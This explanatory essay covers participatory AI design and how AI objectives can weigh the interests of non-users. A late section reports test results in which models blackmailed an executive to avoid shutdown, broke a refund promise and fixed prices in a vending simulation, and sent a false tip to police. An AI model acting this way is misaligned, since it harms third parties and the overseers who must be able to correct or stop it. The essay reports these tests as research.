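Arnstein calls informing, consultation and placation tokenism when officials offer nothing more, because people can speak but can't make anyone act on their views. Consultation does sometimes change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. In New Haven, officials asked a hostile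 meeting for a show of hands on whether it wanted a health clinic, which one observer compared to "asking who favors motherhood".

The ladder is deliberately crude. Arnstein acknowledged that residents want different things, as do officials, and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. People can also be on different rungs for different decisions. Pickers might have a veto over how managers use a score in disciplinary cases but no say in whether the company buys the scoring software.

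### Choices before the first meeting

The earliest choice is whether to build anything. *Which Humans?* (2025) recommends starting from the problem people have and looking for solutions together, with or without AI. A supermarket that asks staff and shoppers how to reduce abuse at the tills may hear about cameras, but also about guards or broken self-checkouts. It would probably miss those alternatives if it asked only how large the face recognition sign should be. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people tend to experience participation as token when it begins after the objectives and data are fixed. Because technology governance often gives marginalised communities little power until harm has happened, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) looked for alternatives in Detroit's food sovereignty movement in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*.

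The deployer has to decide whom to include. The people likely to fare worst have the strongest claim, even if there are few of them. For face recognition, that means people whom staff have wrongly stopped, as well as the guards who have to act on alerts.

The three common ways to select participants are by lottery, through organisations such as unions and advice centres, and by calling for volunteers. A lottery produces a panel that resembles the population and is hard for the deployer to rig, but it can miss the people most affected. If 1% of a town's residents have been wrongly stopped, a random panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Organisations have seen many cases and can answer to members, but they have priorities of their own. Volunteers are motivated and easy to find, but people with two jobs rarely volunteer. A sensible panel might fill half its seats by lottery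 and reserve the rest for people with direct experience, some of whom an advice centre could nominate.

Letting the general public stand in for the people affected is risky. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision on welfare benefits and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly rejected more applicants. Benefit recipients were warier of the AI than non-recipients were. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when British participants could earn a bonus for guessing accurately.

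Participants need to know which decisions are theirs. In a shop that uses facial recognition, these could include who goes on the watchlist and for how long, how closely a face must match before the software raises an alert, and what would make the shop switch the software off. Participants can choose a match threshold without understanding the software's mathematics, but they need someone to tell them what each setting would do. For example, a stricter setting might cut false alerts from ten a week to four but miss two more thieves.

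Taking part in the design of a system requires time and help. *The urban right to AI* notes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and continuing pay. One woman who had answered too many surveys told Arnstein's contemporaries that "the surveyor gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done". Deployers should pay participants at least what they lose by attending, cover childcare and travel, and let the panel choose its own technical adviser. An adviser from the supplier will probably know the product best, but has a reason to defend it.

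Finally, the deployer needs to be under a binding obligation. German works councils have legal rights, but most panels have only the deployer's promise. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) finds that governance frameworks rarely include a concrete way to link what communities say to changes in a system, and proposes a ledger to record those links. A contract could go further, for instance by requiring the deployer to answer every recommendation in writing within 30 days, or to switch the system off after a year unless the panel votes to renew it.

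### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers, sometimes handling more than 100 donations a day, chose which organisation received each one and often picked whichever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

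Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an algorithm to recommend recipients, with 23 participants from among the donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the non-profit's staff. The method, which they call *WeBuildAI*, had four steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation, and chose which should get the food.
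2. Software estimated from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules and then picked the model that represented them better. Ten preferred the software's version and five their own.
3. For each new donation, everyone's model ranked all the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, a voting method, last place earns no points, the place above it earns one, and so on.
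4. The software added up the points and showed the best 12 options to a dispatcher, who made the decision.

Participants thought that the votes of those who knew the operation best should count for more. Their average answers gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

Suppose there are three possible recipients: A is close by, C is in the poorest area, and B is in between. If everyone in a group agreed, the rankings might be:

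| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C | B | A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B | A | C |
| Donors | 11 | B | C | A |

- A: (46 × 2) + (19 × 1) = 111
- B: (46 × 1) + (24 × 1) + (19 × 2) + (11 × 2) = 130
- C: (24 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 59

B wins, although A has the most first-choice votes and is the favourite of the most powerful group. The method favours options that most people can accept.

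The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. Donations went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip fell slightly from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

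These good results came from a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a long drive. They also don't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. An engineer told to favour poor areas and short trips might have matched the 23 participants' results, but nobody built that version for comparison.

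Although the project took participation unusually seriously, the people who ate the donated food had the most at stake and the least direct influence. They had no models of their own, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the donations reached them, and that the non-profit did not have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

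The staff learned from the process that some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives.

### A welfare check in Amsterdam

Benefit claimants in Amsterdam were represented by the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including claimants and advocates, and advised the city on welfare. In late 2021 officials showed the council Smart Check, an algorithm that would score each new application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators. An investigator could ask for bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home.

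The council told the city to stop in March 2022. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, it objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and that such algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the council thought the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and some other variables, leaving 15, and continued with the project. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the council could improve the system but not refuse it.

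The city then tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had been wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The top row suggests bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the bottom row against Dutch people. The city chose to equalise the top row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it is a moral one, and claimants are at least as well placed to make it as data scientists.

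Engineers gave some past cases in the training data more weight than others, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the nationality bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the pilot differ. According to the city's research platform, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse also says the model fully replaced manual screening, which ruled out a direct comparison, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications.

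The city had promised in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", Pulitzer Center reports. The project manager had wanted another year to improve it. By then the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

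The test results and an outside ethics adviser, Hans de Zwart, probably influenced the decision to end Smart Check more than the Participation Council did. The project ended 20 months after the council's letter. Still, the council had warned of discrimination before the city spent much of the money, while Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project.

The system was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the algorithm, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory too. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Participants who can only comment on a fraud detector have little chance to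 propose a system with a different purpose.

### How often participants get real power

Most projects give affected people less say than Amsterdam did. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on a review of 80 research papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design AI, and on interviews with 12 of those authors.

| What the projects did | Number out of 80 |
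|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Let participants shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants shape the model, such as its inputs or objective | 8 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |
| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |

The kind of influence in the first row has almost no value for non-users. A shopper, for example, gains little from choosing the colours on a guard's screen. The zero needs more cautious interpretation, because the reviewers searched for papers about designing AI. If participants had persuaded a team to hire two more caseworkers instead of building an AI system, there would probably have been no such paper to find.

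The interviews suggest that designers often wanted to do more. They blamed deadlines, funding and targets set by senior managers. One researcher said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging, but it does not show that practice has improved since 2023. It included only projects that documented some way for participants to influence decisions. Participants helped define the problem in 85 of its 131 participatory AI projects and took part in governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but they took part in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. Half of the projects were in North America or Europe, partly because the searches were mainly in English and German.

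### Shift workers and citizens' juries

Min Kyung Lee, who led the food donation study, later used similar methods with 25 shift workers and three managers for *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021). Workers compared possible schedules, and software used their answers to model which hours they preferred and how they thought shifts could be shared fairly. Their preferred hours varied widely, but they agreed much more about fairness. Many found that the exercise clarified what they wanted and gave them a sense of power. The study did not test whether schedules built from these models improved anyone's rest or pay.

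If warehouse workers mostly agree on what is fair, a single rule for sharing out heavy aisles may satisfy most of them, but their preferred hours need to be considered individually.

Workers can sometimes act without their employer's cooperation. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, a tool that lets people who do small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk review the employers who post them. It helps workers avoid bad employers but gives them no control over Amazon's software.

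Citizens' juries are better suited to policy than to the details of one system. In a jury, a small group of ordinary people hear from experts, discuss a question over several days and make recommendations. In 2019, two English juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be accurate or explainable when it can't be both. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. The British data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on them for its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

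The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people in 2020. The members heard from police, companies and campaigners, and asked for stronger laws, an independent regulator and minimum standards for technologies such as face recognition. Their advice was not binding, and at the end of 2025 the Home Office was still only consulting on police use of these technologies. Such a council can put public pressure on a government, but it has no power over companies that use the technology, such as supermarkets.

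### Satisfaction, changes and better results

Studies of participation often measure only one of three outcomes: whether participants were satisfied, whether the system changed, or whether the change helped. Reviewers should assess these separately, because participants may enjoy a project that changes nothing, and a change they asked for may make matters worse.

| Project | Participants' views | Changes to the system | Results for people affected | Compared with |
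|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | More trust, with one notable exception | Participants' models ranked the recipients | More even donations, in a simulation | Human dispatchers and random choice |
| Smart Check | The council remained opposed | The city removed age and other variables | New bias in the pilot | Earlier manual screening |
| Shift-work study | A sense of power | Models of workers' preferences | Not tested | No comparison group |

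Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and has the most evidence. All the participants who discussed fairness with the WeBuildAI researchers said the inclusive process had increased their trust in the algorithm and the non-profit. One volunteer nevertheless trusted the non-profit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. That was a reasonable response to new information, but it would count as a failure in a satisfaction survey. *Lost in Translation* (2025) recommends software for large online discussions partly because people who tried it found it more collaborative than a chat room. That finding does not show that any policymaker would act on what they said.

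There is less evidence that participation changes the systems themselves, and most of it comes from case studies. Smart Check is an unusually clear case because the council objected to age as a variable and the city removed it. In most cases, it is hard to tell whether the designers would have made the same change anyway.

The claim that participation produces better results has the weakest evidence. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss, but those users are different from the people affected by a system they never use, such as someone a guard ejects. *Participatory AI* (2025) uses five case studies to illustrate its framework, not to test it. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests comparing participatory and non-participatory systems on fairness, transparency and trust. Neither WeBuildAI nor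 Smart Check made this comparison. A fair test would give two teams the same data and budget, have only one of them work with affected people, and then compare how often each team's system harms someone.

Experiments outside AI show that participation can please people without changing much, and that even an impressive result may not be repeated. The economist Benjamin Olken studied 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local projects such as roads and wells. Some villages, selected at random, voted directly, while the others left the choice to meetings of representatives. Villagers who voted were far more satisfied, but both methods led to much the same projects. In a randomised trial in Uganda, residents and health workers agreed on plans to improve their clinics, and deaths among young children fell by about a third. A much larger trial of a similar programme later found no effect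 on child deaths.

### Participation as cover

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make its product look fair without giving them any power. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the complaint as one about manufacturing consent for undemocratic decisions. A supermarket could invite 12 customers to discuss its cameras, ignore what they say, and then announce that it had developed the system "with the community". The customers would be worse off than if they had not taken part, because their involvement would make the cameras harder to criticise.

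Their second objection is that people already do work that improves AI systems without pay or proper consent, for example by identifying photographs to prove that they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise this as work, let people opt out and pay those who take part. Participation also conflicts with the way companies make money from software. They want to sell the same product everywhere, but a panel of shoppers in London cannot speak for shoppers in Auckland.

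Cost is a real problem, but deployers tend to exaggerate it. Paying each of Amsterdam's 15 council members €25 an hour for 40 hours of work on Smart Check would have cost the city €15,000, about 3% of what it spent on the project. Facilitators and interpreters would add to that. A small shop can't afford a standing panel, but it could share one with other shops that use the same supplier.

Capture is harder to prevent, because whoever pays for a panel usually sets its question and picks its experts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this dependence the main weakness of citizens' assemblies, which have struggled to change the questions they are given. An outside body can choose the experts and let the panel invite its own. The panel should also be free to answer a different question. For example, a panel asked how to make a shop's face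 recognition fair might recommend that the shop first try locking up its liquor.

Even a well-chosen panel may not represent everyone affected. Smart Check's manager doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, because welfare is such an emotional subject. He may have been right, though the national government had recently resigned after wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefit fraud. A panel's strong views are less of a problem if it speaks only for claimants and elected politicians weigh its advice than if it claims to speak for the whole city. Amsterdam's politicians had little chance to do this at first, because city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

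Young, who researches how to make surveillance and AI more accountable, replies in Tech Policy Press that these tensions can be resolved. On this view, affected communities can direct developers to real problems, which makes the technology more valuable. This addresses the complaint about waste but not the one about power, since a company can learn a lot from people and still overrule them.

The highest level of participation is not always best. Delgado and colleagues do not assume that every project should give participants ownership, and a claimants' veto over Smart Check would have preserved a biased manual process. Consultation can be appropriate when the effects are mild or the deployer has to balance the interests of several groups, provided the deployer calls it consultation and says beforehand which decisions it has already made.

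### Telling influence from display

According to Mushkani, a reviewer examining a claim of participation needs at least four facts: the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced, and how their views became decisions. The statement "We engaged with over 200 stakeholders" provides none of these. Smart Check meets the minimum, since anyone can trace the removal of age back to the council.

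Deployers often have plenty of other material to show, some of it persuasive.

| What the deployer shows | What it could hide | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance figures and photographs | Nobody listened | The versions of the system before and after, with the reason for each change |
| High satisfaction scores | The critics had left | Interviews with people who dropped out or voted against |
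| A summary of "what we heard" | The deployer left out awkward advice | The panel's own report, published without the deployer's approval |
| A long list of accepted suggestions | They all concerned wording and colours | A list of the decisions the panel could make or block |
| A panel with respected members | None of them has ever faced the system's worst effects | How members were chosen, by whom, and whom they answer to |

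The panel's strongest objection is usually the most revealing document. The reviewer should find out who read it, whether that person had the authority to stop the project, and what happened next. As with workplace consultation, rejecting an objection doesn't prove the process was a sham if the deployer gave reasons, but the people who objected should have received those reasons before the system went live.

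If the panel never raised a serious objection, the reviewer should ask what its members saw. Members who saw only a demonstration of the software working well had little to object to. They should also have seen the error rates, the cost of the alternatives and a case in which the system harmed somebody.

Whether the panel still meets also matters. Amsterdam's Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. A panel that disbanded at launch cannot object when the supplier adds a feature a year later.

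## Putting non-users' interests into an AI system's objective

Software keeps pursuing its objective while it runs, even if a panel stops meeting. Nobody can consult the neighbours each time an AI controller changes a traffic light, so the objective must include their interests beforehand, or a fixed limit must protect them.

### Why they are missing by default

Most objectives leave non-users out because the people who write them start from numbers they already have. A city's traffic department counts vehicles with sensors in the road, so it can easily tell software to minimise their delay. It often knows about pedestrians only from the button at the crossing, which registers one request whether one person is waiting or thirty. Similarly, a warehouse records every scan but not workers' sore wrists. Leaving pedestrians or wrists out of the objective has the same effect as giving them a weight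 of zero, even if nobody decided that they don't matter.

Language models learn much of their behaviour from ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a research survey, describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and developers train a scoring function on those judgements, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The raters are usually paid workers or users, who read an answer much as the person who asked for it would.

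Suppose a user asks an AI system to write an online review of a plumber, and raters prefer the funnier of two drafts, which accuses the plumber of theft without evidence. The plumber doesn't get to rate the drafts. Developers can tell raters to mark down answers that hurt other people, and often do, but the raters then have to imagine what the plumber would say.

### Weights and a cap

One general way to include everyone is to choose the action *a* that maximises

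**U(a) + Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(a), subject to Hᵢ(a) ≤ c for every person i**

- **U(a)** is the total benefit to users.
- **Eᵢ(a)** is the effect on one non-user, person *i*. It is positive if that person gains and negative if they lose.
- **wᵢ** is the weight on that effect. At 1, a minute of the non-user's time counts as much as a minute of a user's, and at 0 it counts for nothing.
- **Σ** means adding up the weighted effects on all the non-users.
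- **Hᵢ(a)** is the harm to one person, who may be a user or a non-user.
- **c** is the cap, the most harm the system may do to anyone, however much others gain.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers use a road each morning and 200 residents live beside it. Software can choose among three signal plans. The harms to residents include longer waits to cross, noise and fumes, all converted into equivalent minutes.

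| Plan | Saved per driver | Total for drivers | Cost per resident | Total for residents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5,000 | 20 | −4,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 4 | 4,000 | 5 | −1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the objective is driver benefit alone, the software chooses plan A. If it counts everyone's minutes equally, it chooses plan B. If no resident may lose more than two minutes, only plan C is allowed. Plan C is also best for the worst-off people, who lose 20 minutes under plan A, five under plan B and none under plan C. Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection probably favours plan C too, since switching from C to B would save each driver three minutes but make each resident lose five.

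The traffic data are the same in every case, so whoever writes the objective has made a choice about fairness, perhaps without noticing. But people don't have to agree on an exact weight. Plan B has the highest total for any weight on residents between one third and three, so a council that cannot decide whether a resident's minute should count half as much as a driver's or twice as much would get the same plan either way.

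The cap needs a time period as well as a number. If it applied to the weekly average, the city could run plan B on two days out of five and plan C on the other three. Residents would lose two minutes a day on average, and drivers would save 2.2.

The formula needs a cap to limit each resident's loss and a weight to account for their total loss. Plan B's total would be the same if 190 residents lost nothing and ten lost 100 minutes each, and only a cap would rule that out. A plan under which 5,000 residents each lost 1.9 minutes would satisfy the cap, but they would lose 9,500 minutes in total.

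### Software that learns to return the key

Researchers have tested similar formulas in reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Some early work on side effects penalised software for reducing its own future options. That might stop it from breaking a vase it could need later, but not from disturbing a neighbour's sleep. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) had software use some of its own rewards to estimate what is good for others, which works only if they want similar things.

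In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues gave the software estimates of how well others could do after it finished, and added these to its reward. A "caring coefficient" sets how much the others count, like the weight in the formula above.

Experiments tested the idea in a small simulated world where two workers each have to make a box. Both need wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and they lose a point for every step. In one experiment, the workers acted at the same time. One learned from rewards, while the other followed a fixed routine.

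| Weight on the other worker | What the learner does | Learner's score | Other worker's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other worker go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learner loses one point by returning the key and saves the other worker 90, so it will return the key if its objective gives the other worker's points a weight just above one ninetieth. A weight above one only moves eight points from the learner to the other worker. Some real harm also comes from carelessness. If a traffic-light controller keeps pedestrians waiting when no cars are coming, even a tiny weight on the pedestrians' interests would fix it.

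Giving one person's interests a large weight can hurt someone else. In a second scenario, the shortest path to the exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone walked through it. When the owner's interests had no weight, the software walked through the garden. With a weight of one, it went around. With a weight of ten, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third person to take the long way.

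Alamdari and colleagues also compared ways of weighing other people's interests, in a test where software could move a doll that several people would want later. Software rewarded for the average benefit to these people moved the doll closer to most of them. Software rewarded according to how the worst-off person would do minimised the distance for the person furthest away. Software that was penalised for making anyone worse off, but not rewarded for helping, left the doll where it was.

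That third version still does not cap harm. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that software could harm someone and do just enough good to make up for it. Software may also learn never to finish its task, because the penalty for how it leaves the world comes only at the end. They proved that this does not happen under certain conditions, including that every step carries a penalty.

The larger gap is between the grid experiments and real settings. The researchers supplied the other workers' scores and did not try to work out how to get realistic estimates for real people. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that wrong estimates could make a harmful policy look safe. The work appeared at a conference on software agents in 2022, and the group returned to the theme in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024).

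### Letting everyone vote

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

Non-users need to be among the people who give feedback, but that may not be enough. Suppose all 1,200 people in the traffic example rank the plans. Drivers prefer A, then B, then C, and residents rank them in the opposite order. Plan A wins a simple vote by 1,000 to 200. It also wins under the Borda rule, which WeBuildAI used for food donations, with 2,000 points against 1,200 for plan B and 400 for plan C. The residents' rankings show that they like plan A least, but not that each of them would lose 20 minutes under it.

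Training on ratings has a similar weakness. The Bradley-Terry model, a common statistical model, scores answers so that the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same whether the other 30 found the answer slightly boring or thought it would get somebody hurt. By 2026, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, researchers had identified conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule.

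### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model compares possible answers against written principles, and developers train it towards the ones that fit best. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it:

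1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ones.
3. Software divided participants into two groups by how they voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
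4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions.
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

Multiplying the groups' shares of agreement gives some protection to a minority. If 90% of a group of 900 people and 10% of a group of 100 agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores 0.09, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. With only two groups, a small minority can be outnumbered within one of them. Ten people whom shops had wrongly ejected probably would be.

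About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions performed almost equally on language and mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, though the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness. The publicly trained model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts. This result is the most relevant to non-users because the test questions are about people other than the one asking.

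Non-users were only partly included. Participants did not have to use a chatbot, but they had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Huang and colleagues added this filter because pilots without it produced too much spam. The filter also excluded people who pay little attention to AI, who may be the least likely to notice when it affects them. The recruitment company could not balance the sample by race, and nobody outside the United States took part.

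The researchers asked for rules for "our new AI chatbot", so participants probably imagined using it more than being affected by it. Some of their principles, such as "Choose the response that least invades privacy", do protect other people. Another is to choose the response that is most helpful to the user. A non-user's protection would matter most when principles conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve those conflicts.

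Moderators also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do that. An agent with access to email could, so moderators of a similar vote today would have to consider the statement.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle. In 2024 Anthropic adopted one of the project's principles, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI made several changes to its rules in September 2025 after collecting public input, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

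### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about other people

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude should act like a conscientious professional, who does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. If a request could hurt someone, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented to the risk. Ethics generally takes priority over helpfulness when the two conflict. The document also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to attack power grids or water systems.

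OpenAI relies more on a hierarchy of instructions. The current version of its Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, has five core values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and third parties are covered mainly by two of the other values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as one of the company's goals, but says models should not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

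In the formula's terms, Anthropic gives other people's interests a weight and adds a few caps, while OpenAI comes closer to serving the user within caps. The two differ in emphasis, and neither gives a number for the weight.

Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has told agents to minimise irreversible actions, disclose them and prefer the least disruptive option. The October 2026 version moved this principle from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. OpenAI's absolute limits stayed the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference. It is still a step in the wrong direction for non-users, because side effects often fall on them and a user has no authority to accept harm on their behalf.

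The new version also has a root-level rule that a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police began as an example task.

Someone harmed by a model cannot easily hold either company to these documents. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that Anthropic's constitution is in practice a training tool, not a source of legal liability.

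### How models have treated third parties in tests

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI published compliance rates for earlier models, ranging from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. These scores cover everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well overall and still treat non-users badly.

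Simulations in which a model's goal conflicts with someone else's interests are more revealing. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional firms and gave them access to email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in most of theirs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and these models are now old.

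In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated vending machine business and do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and never paid it, and it fixed prices with competitors. An objective that contains only the owner's profit gives a capable system a reason to do both, even if its developer has trained it to be honest.

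### Adding up preferences or treating claims fairly

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling object to aligning AI with what users intend or with general helpfulness. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they argue that developers have to justify a system to everyone it affects, including people who disagree about what is valuable, and that the system should follow principles that come from a fair process.

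A person's preferences do not always match what they can fairly claim. A driver who dislikes cyclists would prefer traffic lights that make them wait, and a formula that adds up preferences counts that preference in the driver's favour. In a fair process, the driver would have to offer a reason that cyclists could accept, and dislike is not one. A resident who has grown used to the noise and stopped complaining may express only a weak preference for quiet, but still has a strong claim to sleep.

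Defenders of aggregation can answer that a controller has to decide how many seconds of green each road gets, and a principle such as "treat residents fairly" does not produce a number. A fair process could also end in deadlock or be controlled by whoever attends the meetings. These are good points, but they concern how to apply a principle more than how to justify it. The two approaches are compatible if a fair process chooses the weights and the cap, and the software uses them to calculate the signal times. The process should also decide which effects count, so that the driver's dislike of cyclists is excluded.

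### Comparing losses between people

The traffic example depended on planners being able to convert noise and fumes into minutes in a car. Economists often do this by estimating what people would pay to avoid a nuisance, but richer people can pay more for quiet, so the method tends to send traffic down poorer streets. Alamdari and colleagues met the same problem in their simulations, because different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for this, but admit that the right values may be hard to find.

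Rankings avoid the conversion, but they don't show how large each loss is. Also, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

A cap on harm to non-users requires less comparison of interests than a weight does. A city can enforce a limit on how often traffic noise wakes a resident without knowing how many driver-minutes a night's sleep is worth. Whoever sets the limit will probably still consider the drivers, but can also draw on medical evidence about sleep.

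### Exaggeration

People who know their answers will shape an objective have a reason to exaggerate. If all the residents claimed more than three times their real costs, the total would favour plan C over plan B. If the drivers overstated their savings by as much, they would get plan A.

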